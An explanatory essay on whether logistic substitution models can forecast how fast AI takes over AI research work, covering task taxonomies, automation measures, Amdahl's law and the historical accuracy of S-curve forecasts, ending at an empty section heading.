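# Can logistic substitution models forecast how fast AI takes over AI research?

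## What work in an AI lab could AI take over?

Forecasters use logistic substitution models to predict how a new technology will replace an old one. They fit an S-shaped curve to the new technology's share of a market or activity so far, then extend the curve forward. The method might also apply to AI research and development (AI R&D), the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. The companies that build the most advanced AI models now use them to write code, run experiments and grade results, which people did almost entirely by hand a few years ago.

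AI systems could replace human labor in AI labs in coding, experiment design and model evaluation. Whether a logistic substitution curve can forecast how quickly this will happen depends partly on how often curves fitted early in past substitutions correctly forecast the rest. It also depends on the data, because fitting a curve requires measuring the share of AI research done by AI. Measuring that share requires a defined set of research tasks as the denominator and a rule for deciding when AI, rather than a person, has done a task.

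### One improvement, from idea to adoption

Research scientists and research engineers do most of the research at a large AI lab. The scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. The engineers write the code, watch the experiments, fix bugs and build datasets. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides the work this way but notes that the roles overlap. The report grew out of a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, held in July 2025.

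The research group Epoch AI offers a finer breakdown in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O*NET is a US government database of about 1,000 occupations and their tasks. Economists use it to study automation, but its closest entry to an AI researcher has tasks as broad as "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch's researchers wrote their own list of more than sixty tasks and grouped them into six phases. Envisioning's *O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a short reference entry, names the phases in order: decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate.

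An invented example shows what happens in each. Suppose a team suspects that its language model wastes computation on long documents because it compares every word with every other word. A version that compares only selected pairs, a method called sparse attention, might use less computation and work nearly as well.

In the *decide* phase, the team or its managers judge whether this idea should get people and chips ahead of other ideas. In *design*, the team turns the hunch into a test. They plan to train several small models on the same data, with and without the change, and settle beforehand which result would count as success. In *build*, someone writes the new attention code, finds out why it crashes, and tunes it until it runs efficiently. *Run* covers the training. Epoch divides this phase into monitoring runs, keeping the computing clusters healthy, and keeping the service to users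 reliable, so it includes catching a training run that has started to go wrong and restoring it. In *analyze*, the team works out whether the model that uses less compute is as good and whether a gain in small models is likely to survive in a large one. In *communicate*, they write a memo telling colleagues what happened. If the lab then considers putting sparse attention into its next big model, it returns to the *decide* phase.

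Coding belongs mostly to *build*, although runs and analyses need scripts too. Experiment design has its own phase, but its most important choice, which idea to test, comes under *decide*. Evaluation is harder to place because it includes designing a benchmark, building it, running the model through it, and deciding what the scores mean. Saying that AI "does the evaluation" could therefore mean that it grades answers, which labs already leave to language models on a massive scale, according to Toner and colleagues, or that it judges whether a surprising result is real.

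The borders between phases are also partly subjective. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers and likewise sorted their work into six areas, but put writing code under "designing experiments" and planning experiments under "creating hypotheses". AI's share of experiment design therefore can't be compared directly between Owen's scheme, where it covers coding, and Epoch's, where it covers planning.

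AI's share of a lab's work would also depend on whether tasks are weighted equally, by hours or by value. Owen's interviewees described high-level planning as taking little dedicated time but being crucial to a project, whereas debugging and watching training runs take many hours. Epoch's researchers split a task in their list wherever AI might take over its parts at very different times, and they split especially finely where the work calls for judgment. A plain count of tasks therefore gives judgment more weight than it would with a shorter list.

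### When has AI "done" a task?

Epoch's researchers rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 to 5.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | All of the work |
| 1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before |
| 2 (assists) | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of it and review everything |
| 3 (collaborates) | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and stitch the pieces together |
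| 4 (leads) | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5 (autonomous) | The whole task | Little or nothing |

The ratings are judgments that Epoch calls quite subjective. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, nevertheless uses Epoch's levels, relabeled AL0 to AL5, in its index of research automation. The index is one of the public indicators it proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. By Anthropic's count, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, and more than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or above, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The automation share, *f*, is the fraction of a defined set of research tasks that AI does instead of people. On those figures, *f* is about 26% if "does" means leading the task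 and over 90% if collaborating is enough.

### Ability, use, replacement and speed

In arguments about automated research, people often conflate four quantities: what AI can do in a test, how much people use it, how much human labor it replaces, and how much it speeds up research.

The best-known measure of ability is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled people to attempt software tasks, times them, and has a model try the same tasks several times each. The model succeeds less often as the tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the model's time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR finds that length by fitting a logistic curve to a single model's results across task lengths, which is different from using a logistic curve to track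 substitution over time. When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their coauthors introduced the measure, leading models had a horizon of around 50 minutes. In May 2026 METR warned that its task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI R&D are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

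An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person eight hours, and a model is usually several times faster on the tasks it can do. Such a horizon does not show that the model can do a day of any researcher's job. METR built its task set from self-contained problems that a computer could score, and the people it timed were new to each problem, more like a contractor in the first week than an experienced member of the team. Even within that set, a horizon is an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it succeeded every time on a third and failed every time on another third.

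Real work tends to be messier than benchmark tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning a research project, and graded them by the standard Epoch expects of people. The best two models scored 65% on average. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark scores can overstate how well models do real work, because test makers favor tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for the test.

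Use is how much work staff actually hand over to AI, measured for instance by the fraction of new code that AI writes. Toner and colleagues treat benchmark scores as leading indicators, since ability comes before adoption, and figures on use inside companies as trailing ones. But use can rise without displacing anybody. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's systems that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites the fixes as work that would not otherwise have happened. They count toward AI's share of the company's code even though they took no work away from a programmer.

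A substitution model needs the figure for replacement, which is hard to define precisely. The economics literature that Owen reviews distinguishes technology that takes over a whole task from technology that makes a worker faster at it or lets a less skilled worker do it. An engineer who used to write code and now reviews Claude's has experienced some mixture of these. Toner and colleagues deliberately don't separate augmentation from replacement, because real workflows combine them. That is sensible in a description of how labs work, but anyone fitting a substitution curve has to define replacement and use the same definition every year.

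Finally, speed is how fast the models improve. One measure is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If sparse attention let a lab train an equally good model with half the computation, the lab's effective compute would double with the same chips. If the lab also tripled its number of chips, its effective compute would rise sixfold. Companies can track algorithmic efficiency by the amount of computation needed to bring a model's training loss, a measure of its prediction errors, down to a fixed level.

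People usually express AI's contribution to this work as uplift, the factor by which AI raises what researchers produce. That factor depends on which output is measured. Uplift in coding refers to software. An uplift of three in researcher labor means that AI helps as much as if every researcher worked three times as fast. Uplift in overall AI progress is usually smaller than uplift in researcher labor, because progress also depends on computing power, which does not grow just because researchers work faster. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that research labor would have to go about five times as fast for AI progress to go twice as fast.

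Estimates of the speedup at Anthropic differ widely depending on what is measured. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead examined how fast the models were improving. According to a summary by the website Globaia, it found that they were likely improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

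### Amdahl's law

AI can automate a large share of research work and still speed it up only modestly, partly because of Amdahl's law. Under this rule from computer science, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. Suppose a project fills a researcher's 40-hour week, and AI makes 75% of the work instant. The project now takes ten hours, so the researcher can finish four a week. Further improvements to the automated part cannot raise that number, because that part already takes no time.

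In general, if AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the original working time by a factor *s*, output rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If *p* is 0.75 and *s* has no limit, output rises fourfold. If AI made the same work only ten times faster, output would rise about 3.1-fold. The limit on output rises slowly at first, then steeply, as AI takes over more of the work. It is twofold when AI takes over half of the work, tenfold at 90%, and a hundredfold at 99%. This matters for forecasts because S-shaped curves that level off at 90% and 99% look much alike on a chart, but the limit on the lab's output is ten times higher at 99%.

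Anthropic reports that human review became a bottleneck once Claude was producing far more code, as Amdahl's law would predict. But the law assumes a fixed mix of work, and a lab can change that mix by automating the bottleneck. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they are merged. A lab can also drop a task altogether. For example, Epoch AI suggests that AI systems might not need memos summarizing experiments if they have other ways of passing results to one another.

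### Why the forecast matters

Unlike most technologies, AI is taking over some of the work of improving itself. If AI helps a lab find improvements sooner, the next model arrives earlier, can do more of the research, and may shorten the wait for the model after that. The computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that machines smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion" in this way. OpenAI has since announced the goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

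Toner and colleagues see two dangers in a quick shift from mostly human to mostly automated AI research. People in the labs would understand less about how new systems were developed, and everyone else, including governments, would have less time to notice a dangerous ability and respond to it. Both dangers depend greatly on whether the shift takes two years or fifteen.

The experts at the Georgetown workshop disagreed about where automation leads, which affects what a curve for *f* could show. Some expected AI to take over tasks until no people were left in the process, with progress accelerating throughout. Research might also become almost fully automated and still slow down, because each improvement takes more resources than the last; *f* would then approach 100% but be a poor guide to the speed of progress. Others thought AI would take over coding and running experiments but stall on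 setting new research directions, which would keep *f* well below 100%. Some participants' expectations fitted what the report calls an expanding pie, in which every round of automation creates new kinds of work that only people can do. AI's share of today's tasks could then reach 100% while researchers stayed busy with new ones.

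## How does a logistic substitution model turn early data into a forecast?

Most logistic substitution models build on the one in *A simple substitution model of technological change* (Fisher and Pry, 1971). For two technologies that meet the same need, such as natural and synthetic rubber, Fisher and Pry tracked each one's share of the market instead of the amount sold. They assumed that once the new technology has a few percent of the market, it will replace the old one completely, and that the percentage growth of its share is proportional to the share the old technology still holds.

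### The equation and the straight line

The assumption about growth can be written as a differential equation. If *f* is the new technology's share (for AI research, the automation share) and *r* is a constant, then

d*f*/d*t* = *r* · *f*(1 − *f*).

Suppose *r* is 0.5 per year. When *f* is 2%, the share grows by about one percentage point a year. It grows fastest at 50%, by 12.5 points a year. At 98%, growth is back to about one point a year because little is left to replace. Plotted over time, the share forms an S-shaped curve.

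To solve the equation, divide both sides by *f*(1 − *f*). The left side is then the rate of change of ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)), which is the logit of *f*, and the right side is just *r*. The logit therefore rises by the same amount every year. If *T* is the date when the new technology reaches half the market, where the logit is zero, then

ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) = *r*(*t* − *T*), or equivalently *f* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *T*))).

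A forecaster converts each observed share to its logit, plots the logits against time, fits a straight line to them, and extends it. The line has slope *r* and crosses zero at time *T*.

Fisher and Pry summarized the speed of a substitution by its takeover time, the time the new technology's share takes to rise from 10% to 90%. Over that period, the logit of that share rises from −ln 9 to ln 9, an increase of 2 ln 9, or ln 81. It rises by *r* each year, so the takeover time in years is ln(81)/*r*, or about 4.39/*r*.

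Fisher and Pry collected 17 substitutions, which Peterka (1977) lists in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*. The takeover time was 58 years for synthetic rubber and 10.5 years for the basic oxygen furnace in steelmaking. When Fisher and Pry rescaled time to allow for these differences, all 17 cases fell close to a single curve. The main outliers were the figures for synthetic rubber during the Second World War, when a large effort went into speeding up the switch. Some of the 17 substitutions were far from finished. For example, plastic was not projected to replace half the metal in cars until 1981, ten years after the paper came out, so much of that curve was a forecast.

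### Why a few percent?

The equation has no threshold at a few percent. If *r* is positive, any share above zero eventually rises to 100%, and if *r* is negative, the newcomer dies out even from a large share. Peterka gives the airship, which lost to the airplane, as an example of a newcomer that died out. The claim that a substitution past a few percent will run to completion therefore assumes that *r* will stay positive, because the growth by that point reflects a real advantage that will last.

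There is some evidence that growth before that point is misleading. Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979) studied about 300 cases of competition between energy sources. *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* describes how a new energy source first grows quickly on outside capital, which the paper calls "investment in faith". Growth slows when the source has to pay its own way, usually by the time it has 2% or 3% of the market. A line fitted to the points before this slowdown would be too steep.

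The threshold is only a rule of thumb. Natural gas tended to keep its early pace until it had as much as 10% of the market, possibly because it could use pipes that cities already had. When a new source had not yet shown a kink, Marchetti and Nakicenovic often took the slope from earlier substitutions in the same energy system instead of the source's own data.

### Why the curve should be logistic

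The oldest explanation for logistic growth is imitation. If people adopt a technology after meeting someone who uses it, the rate of new adoptions depends on how often users meet non-users. With random mixing, that rate is proportional to *f*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of people who already use the technology. Infections spread in a similar way. Griliches (1960) described S-shaped growth in American farmers' use of hybrid corn, and found the same pattern for combines and other farm machines. In *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961), Edwin Mansfield tested a model of imitation on twelve innovations in four industries. He found that firms adopted an innovation faster when it was more profitable and more slowly when it needed a larger investment.

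Not everyone waits to copy others. An article in Communications of the ACM describes imitators as people who choose whatever seems to have the biggest following, and discusses the Bass model, which marketing researchers use to forecast sales of new products. The Bass model combines imitation with adoption by people who decide independently:

d*f*/d*t* = (*p* + *q* · *f*)(1 − *f*).

Here *p* is the rate of independent adoption and *q* is the strength of imitation. When *p* is zero, this is the Fisher-Pry equation. Otherwise, the slope on the logit scale is *q* + *p*/*f*, which is largest at the start. If *p* is 0.01 and *q* is 0.5, the slope is 1.0 when the share is 2% but only 0.55 when it reaches 20%. A forecaster who fitted a straight line to the earliest data would therefore expect substitution to happen almost twice as fast as it will. This could happen in a company where managers order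 the first teams to use a tool and the rest pick it up from colleagues.

A logistic curve can also arise without any imitation. If the old and new technologies each grow exponentially, but the new one grows faster, the ratio of new to old, *f*/(1 − *f*), also grows exponentially. The logarithm of that ratio is a straight line over time, and its slope, *r*, is the difference between the two growth rates. House, Johnson and Thomas (2022) use this reasoning in *Logistic growth* to explain how one COVID-19 variant replaces another. In late 2021, when Omicron made up less than 2% of cases in Scotland, House projected its takeover there, and the projection closely matched what happened. It did not require an estimate of total infections, because anything that changes both growth rates by the same amount leaves *r* the same.

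Peterka applied the same logic to industry. He assumed that once a technology is established, its producers pay for new capacity out of their own earnings. Each technology then grows at a rate of

(price − unit cost) / (investment needed per unit of yearly capacity).

If the old and new technologies sell at the same price and need the same investment, the price cancels out when one growth rate is subtracted from the other, leaving

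*r* = (old unit cost − new unit cost) / (investment needed per unit of yearly capacity).

Suppose steel costs $500 a ton to make the old way and $400 the new way, and each ton of yearly capacity costs $1,000 to build. Then *r* is 0.1 per year and the takeover time is about 44 years. If the new process saved $200 a ton instead of $100, the takeover time would be about 22 years. In principle, a forecaster could work out the curve from costs before any market-share data existed. Peterka also showed that small differences in the investment needed have little effect on the result, and that buyers' willingness to pay more for a better product can count as a reduction in its cost.

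The weak point of Peterka's model is its assumption that producers finance their own growth. Spinrad (1980) noted in *Market Substitution Models and Economic Parameters* that this assumption matches the pricing rules of centrally planned economies better than those of market economies, where capital moves between industries. He built two alternatives for market economies and found that both could be written in the same general form as Peterka's model. But in Peterka's model a cheap new technology spreads very quickly through an industry that has stopped growing, whereas in both of Spinrad's it does not spread at all. A good logistic fit is therefore little evidence of which mechanism is at work, or of what would happen to *r* if conditions changed.

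Costs also change during a substitution. Robinson (1980), in *Technological Learning, Technological Substitution, and Technological Change*, modeled two technologies whose costs fall as producers gain experience. Producers of the newer technology have more left to learn, so its costs fall faster. This raises its sales, which gives its producers more experience. If a technology starts out far too expensive, its producers may never gain that experience unless they find buyers who will pay a high price. Plastics, for example, replaced tortoiseshell and whalebone before they replaced glass and metal.

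Robinson's model implies that *r* could change over time. Peterka thought it might stay roughly constant, because experience reduces both running costs and the investment needed, and *r* depends on their ratio. He also showed that an average value works well as long as *r* does not vary too much. That is less reassuring for a technology whose costs or abilities change severalfold during the forecast period.

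### More than two competitors

The Fisher-Pry equation only works for two technologies. Energy markets usually have more, and if wood, coal, oil and gas each followed their own logistic curve, their shares would not add up to 100%. In *Primary Energy Substitution Models*, Marchetti (1975) dealt with this by always giving the oldest technology that is still growing whatever share the others leave.

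For example, suppose coal has 30% of the market and is declining, gas has 20% and is growing, and oil has the other 50%. If coal falls to 20% and gas rises to 35%, oil is left with 45%. Oil has started to decline because gas is growing faster than coal is shrinking. In Marchetti and Nakicenovic's full model, each technology grows logistically, passes through a non-logistic saturation period, and then declines logistically. New technologies don't affect those already in decline.

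Peterka's investment equation handles several competitors without a special rule. The ratio between any two shares grows or shrinks exponentially, so its logarithm follows a straight line. Each technology's share is its starting share times its exponential growth factor, divided by the sum of these products for all the technologies. Peterka regarded Marchetti's rule as a good approximation to this more general law.

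When several technologies compete, one can grow well past a few percent of the market and still never take it over. Marchetti, Nakicenovic and colleagues (1978, executive summary) pointed out that no fuel had ever supplied all the world's energy. The leading fuel peaked at 60% to 70% before the next one displaced it. The models also cannot predict when a new competitor will appear. In an AI lab, work that people and AI do together could be a middle competitor that replaces unaided human work for a while, then loses ground to work that AI leads.

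### A worked example

Suppose AI does 2% of a fixed set of research tasks one year and 5% the next. The logits are −3.89 and −2.94, so *r* is about 0.95 per year. If that rate continues, the forecast is that AI will do half the tasks, which corresponds to a logit of zero, after another 2.94/0.95, or about 3.1 years. The takeover time, from 10% to 90% of the tasks, is 4.39/0.95, or about 4.6 years.

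If AI was really doing 3% of the tasks at the first reading, not 2%, the slope falls to 0.53, AI reaches half the tasks 5.5 years after the second reading instead of 3.1, and the takeover time rises to 8.3 years. An error of one percentage point has a large effect here because the logit scale stretches out small shares. Going from 2% to 3% raises the logit by 0.42, compared with 0.04 for going from 50% to 51%.

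The original figures could also be right but the assumed ceiling could be wrong. If AI can only ever do half of these tasks, the equation becomes d*f*/d*t* = *r* · *f*(1 − *f*/0.5), and the forecaster should express each share as a fraction of the ceiling. The readings of 2% and 5% then become 4% and 10% of the ceiling, which gives a slope of 0.98. This curve also passes exactly through both points, but it never goes above 50%.

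| Years after the 5% reading | 2% then 5%, ceiling 100% | 3% then 5%, ceiling 100% | 2% then 5%, ceiling 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 8% | 11% |
| 2 | 26% | 13% | 22% |
| 3 | 47% | 21% | 34% |
| 5 | 86% | 43% | 47% |
| 10 | over 99% | 91% | 50% |

A year later, the curves with different ceilings differ by less than one percentage point, which is below the measurement error in the second column. Yet one levels off at almost complete automation and the other with people still doing half the work.

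### What a forecast needs

A forecast needs a fixed market, which for AI research means using the same set of tasks and the same definition of AI "doing" a task in each measurement. Counting work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as Anthropic's 800 automated fixes, makes the fitted line too steep. Suppose a team has 100 hours of work and AI does 5 of them. If AI then does 5 hours of extra work, its share rises from 5% to about 9.5%, even though it has not replaced any more human work.

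The new technology's advantage also has to stay steady. In the worked example, if *r* doubled right after the 5% reading, AI would reach half the tasks in about 1.6 years instead of 3.1. Modis (2007) argues in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* that a forecast holds only if the kinds of events in the historical data continue. When marketers asked him what would happen if a competitor launched a powerful new product, he would ask how often this had happened already. If the answer was "many times", the curve already reflected such launches. By that reasoning, a curve fitted to AI labs' data would account for new models arriving at the usual pace, but not for a faster pace caused by AI doing the research.

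A forecaster has to know the ceiling, or at least support it with something other than the early points. Fisher and Pry set it at 100%, which is reasonable for two ways of making the same steel, but less so when the new technology is only better at part of the job. In Robinson's account, mechanical fruit picking spread slowly, and only where labor was expensive, because even in the long run it was not much cheaper than picking by hand. In *The Test of Technological Forecasting Models*, Chen compared models on the spread of household appliances in Japan and found that Fisher and Pry's did better when there were many data points and the share could reach 100%. Software can estimate the ceiling, but Modis found that fitting programs tend to put it too low. Trajtenberg and Yitzhaki also warn in *The Diffusion of Innovations* that assuming a logistic curve can lead to large errors in the estimated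 speed.

Finally, the forecast needs enough early data. Marchetti and colleagues noted that two points are enough to fit each curve and that more points only reduce noise, but this assumes that the ceiling is known and the curve is logistic. If the ceiling has to be estimated from the data, much more data is needed. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) reports on about 35,000 fits to simulated data. When the data covered at least half of the curve and each point was accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling was within 20% of the true value, with 90% confidence. In the worked example with a ceiling of 50%, AI would reach the halfway point of the curve only when it was doing a quarter of the tasks, more than two years after the 5% reading.

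## How accurate have logistic substitution forecasts been?

Logistic curves fit finished substitutions very well, but this is weak evidence that they can forecast. Someone who fits a curve to a finished substitution already knows where it leveled off, whereas a forecaster has only the early part. Forecasts published in advance are a better test, followed by hindcasts, in which a researcher fits the model to old data only and compares its forecast with what happened next. Hindcasts can still make a model look too good, because the researcher usually knows the outcome when choosing the case and the method.

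### The Fisher-Pry cases

Most of Fisher and Pry's 17 substitutions were fits to past data, not forecasts. For each one, Peterka lists the takeover time and the year the new technology reaches half the market on the fitted curve. Those two figures are enough to calculate the new technology's share on each curve in 1971, when Fisher and Pry published.

| New technology / old technology | Takeover time (years) | Half the market | Share in 1971 on the curve |
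|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic / natural rubber | 58 | 1956 | 76% |
| Synthetic / natural fibers | 58 | 1969 | 54% |
| Plastic / natural leather | 57 | 1957 | 75% |
| Margarine / butter | 56 | 1957 | 75% |
| Electric arc / open-hearth specialty steels | 47 | 1947 | 90% |
| Water-based / oil-based house paint | 43 | 1967 | 60% |
| Open-hearth / Bessemer steel | 42 | 1907 | over 99% |
| Sulfate / tree-tapped turpentine | 42 | 1959 | 78% |
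| Titanium dioxide / lead and zinc oxide pigments | 26 | 1949 | 98% |
| Plastic / hardwood floors in homes | 25 | 1966 | 71% |
| Plastic / other pleasure-boat hulls | 20 | 1966 | 75% |
| Organic / inorganic insecticides | 19 | 1946 | over 99% |
| Synthetic / natural tire fibers | 17.5 | 1948 | over 99% |
| Plastic / metal in cars | 16 | 1981 | 6% |
| Basic oxygen / open-hearth steel | 10.5 | 1968 | 78% |
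| Detergent / soap, United States | 8.75 | 1951 | over 99% |
| Detergent / soap, Japan | 8.25 | 1962 | over 99% |

The median takeover time was 26 years. In 16 of the 17 cases, the new technology already had more than half the market on the fitted curve when the paper came out. Only plastic in cars was at an early stage.

That forecast failed. The curve rises from 6% in 1971 to 50% in 1981 and 90% in 1989, but cars are still made mostly of metal. *Steel in Motor Vehicles*, a US Bureau of Mines report by Weinberg, Harris and White, looked back over 35 years and found that plastics and aluminum had displaced only some of the steel. *Plastics lose market share to lightweight steel in US autos* (Hodges, 2015) reported that American carmakers were using less plastic, and that steel and glass manufacturers had won back business they had lost up to 2009. The most likely mistake was the assumed ceiling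 of 100%. Plastic works well for dashboards and bumpers, but it is much harder to make an engine or a frame from it.

A forecast could also fail when the substitution was already more than half complete. The margarine curve reaches 90% in 1985, but Americans later went back to butter and now eat more butter than margarine.

### Forecasting the world's energy

The largest test of the method began in the 1970s at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna. Marchetti and Nakicenovic examined about 300 cases there, covering the whole world, single countries, and parts of energy systems such as electric utilities. The world's mix of energy sources changed slowly and regularly. A new source took about 100 years to go from 1% to 50% of the market, which corresponds to a takeover time of about 96 years.

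The hindcasts looked impressive, and Marchetti and Nakicenovic wrote that the energy system seemed to have "a schedule, a will, and a clock". Using only data from 1900 to 1920, the model closely reproduced the next 50 years of world energy shares, despite a depression and a world war. The worst forecast, for natural gas, was off by about 7% at the end of the period; gas had only 2% of the market by 1920. In an earlier test, Marchetti used American data from before 1940 to calculate oil's share of US energy up to 1970, and Peterka reports an error below 1%.

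These hindcasts were not entirely blind. Their parameters came from 1900 to 1920, but Marchetti had seen the following decades when he worked out his rule for handling several competitors from the historical data.

The forecasts for the years after 1978 were a fairer test. Marchetti and Nakicenovic forecast that nuclear power would supply 6% of the world's primary energy in 2000, and it supplied about 6% or 7%, depending on how statisticians convert nuclear electricity into primary energy. However, the logistic curve contributed little to this accuracy. Nuclear power then had only about 2% of the market, too little to estimate a reliable slope, so they based the forecast on power plants already under construction or planned.

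The curve was much less accurate after those plants were built. Growth from 2% in the late 1970s to 6% in 2000 implies a slope of about 0.05 per year. Continuing at that slope would have given nuclear power more than 15% of the market by 2025, but it had about 5%. For West Germany, where the share was 2.2% in 1976, Marchetti and Nakicenovic considered their curve rather pessimistic and "presumably realistic as a lower limit", but Germany closed its last nuclear plants in 2023.

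Gas's share also grew much more slowly than the model implied. Marchetti and Nakicenovic found that coal, oil and gas had all gained share at almost the same rate. At that rate, gas would have gone from 2% in 1920 to about 45% in 2000. With 6% for nuclear power, this would have left less than half the market for oil, coal and wood together. Gas supplied between a fifth and a quarter of the world's energy in 2000, and still supplies only about a quarter. Oil and coal supplied about 60% in 2000.

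The forecasts failed most clearly on coal. Its share of world energy had been falling for decades, and Marchetti and Nakicenovic saw no sign of a revival in the West German data. But coal still had about a quarter of the world market in 2000, and its share then rose to almost 30% in the early 2010s, mainly because China burned so much. No slope could have produced this rise, because a declining source cannot recover in the model.

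The forecasts failed partly because the fuels' relative advantages changed. Nuclear plants became more expensive and met political opposition, and the fastest growth in energy demand moved to a country with a lot of cheap coal. The earlier hindcasts gave little warning of this because the wars and depressions they covered, though much larger shocks, had disrupted the whole energy market without permanently changing which fuel was gaining on which.

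Modis makes his forecasts conditional on the kinds of events in the historical data continuing. A defender of the method could use this condition to explain failed forecasts. The condition is reasonable but hard to check in advance. If a forecaster can decide afterward that a new kind of event spoiled the forecast, failed forecasts can't be used to judge the method.

Modis acknowledges that he has seen later data invalidate excellent fits. His own forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years, even though he had adjusted it for the tendency of fits to level off too early. When Golden and Zantek criticized the forecast, he replied that 18% was within the error he would expect at 95% confidence.

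### Why early data say little about the ceiling

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why good fits so often lead to bad forecasts. An S-curve combines growth with something that slows the growth down. Early data contain a lot of information about the growth but very little about the slowdown, which has barely begun. After the point of fastest growth, new data pin down the ceiling but add little information about the initial growth rate.

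Three perfectly accurate points determine a logistic curve, including its ceiling, but only because the logistic equation assumes that growth slows in a particular way from the start. Sandberg and colleagues also consider a curve that grows by a constant percentage until it reaches half its ceiling, then slows. If one technology of this kind will stop at 50% of the market and another at 100%, their curves can be identical until both reach 25%, so even unlimited perfect data from before that point could not distinguish them. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to that data will still get an estimate of the ceiling, but the estimate will come from the assumed equation rather than the data.

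Forecasts could also go wrong if early users differ from later ones. Marketing researchers often divide customers into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. All the early data come from the first two groups. If the other groups respond differently to the technology, the early data don't show when growth will slow or where it will stop.

Fitted logistic curves tend to level off too soon. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and repeatedly fitted a logistic curve as cases accumulated. Until the epidemic reached its midpoint, the fits placed the midpoint close to the latest data. The same error appears in real forecasts. A paper from July 2020 predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, but by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production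 would peak between 1985 and 2000. A growing number of papers announced that the peak was near, but production kept rising.

These forecasts were about totals, which have no obvious maximum. The Fisher-Pry model instead forecasts a share and assumes it will eventually reach 100%. That assumption worked for Omicron but not for plastic in cars.

### How large the errors are

In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien fitted the Bass model, which combines imitation with independent adoption, to data on twelve innovations and refitted it as they added later observations. The estimated ceiling on adoption was often close to the number of people who had adopted so far. Each 10% increase in observed adoption raised the estimated ceiling by about 5% and lowered the estimated strength of imitation by about 10%.

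Van den Bulte and Lilien showed that the estimates can drift even when the Bass model is correct. They generated artificial data from the model, fitted the same model to it, and found about as much drift as for the real innovations. In conditions typical of marketing, the fits could put the ceiling 20% too low and the strength of imitation 30% too high. The errors were larger when the data were noisier, there were fewer data points, or adoption was further from its ceiling.

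*A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis, tested forecasts made at earlier stages of growth. For each test, Wagenvoort generated 10,000 artificial logistic curves, each with 50 data points and a small amount of noise, and fitted them without knowing the ceiling. When the data stopped at 5% of the true ceiling, the median ceiling estimated by the standard Fisher-Pry method was only about 40% of the true value. Half of the estimates were between 20% and 55% of it.

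Fitting the S-curve directly to the raw figures by nonlinear least squares gave a better median estimate of the ceiling, about 70% of the true value. But the middle half of the estimates ranged from 20% of the true ceiling to 20 times it. With both methods, the estimates stayed too low until the data covered 30% to 40% of the curve. Underestimating the ceiling also made the midpoint seem too close. At 5% of the ceiling, the true midpoint was ten years away, but the median Fisher-Pry estimate was seven. Forecasts made at that point followed the real curve until about 20% of the ceiling and then flattened much too soon.

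The estimated growth rate was much more reliable, with little bias even early on. This suggests that an early logistic fit forecasts the next few years better than it forecasts the final level.

Wagenvoort found a way to correct estimates of the ceiling. He simulated many curves with the estimated growth rate and noise, measured how far fits to those curves underestimated the ceiling, and raised the original estimate to compensate. For data ending at 5% of the ceiling, this removed the bias from the median estimate, but the middle half of the estimates still ranged from about 60% to 125% of the true ceiling. The correction also requires knowing what kind of noise the data contain, and it works less well when the data are very noisy.

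A forecaster also cannot assume that an early estimate of the ceiling is too low. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* (Bemmaor and Lee, 2002) found that the Bass model's estimates can drift in opposite directions depending on whether the adoption curve is lopsided toward its beginning or its end. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026), a study of home solar panels, repeatedly removed the most recent month of data and refitted a logistic curve. The estimates stabilized only when the data included the peak in new installations. When the data ended before the peak, the estimates were biased in a different direction from the one earlier research had reported.

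### Do more complicated models forecast better?

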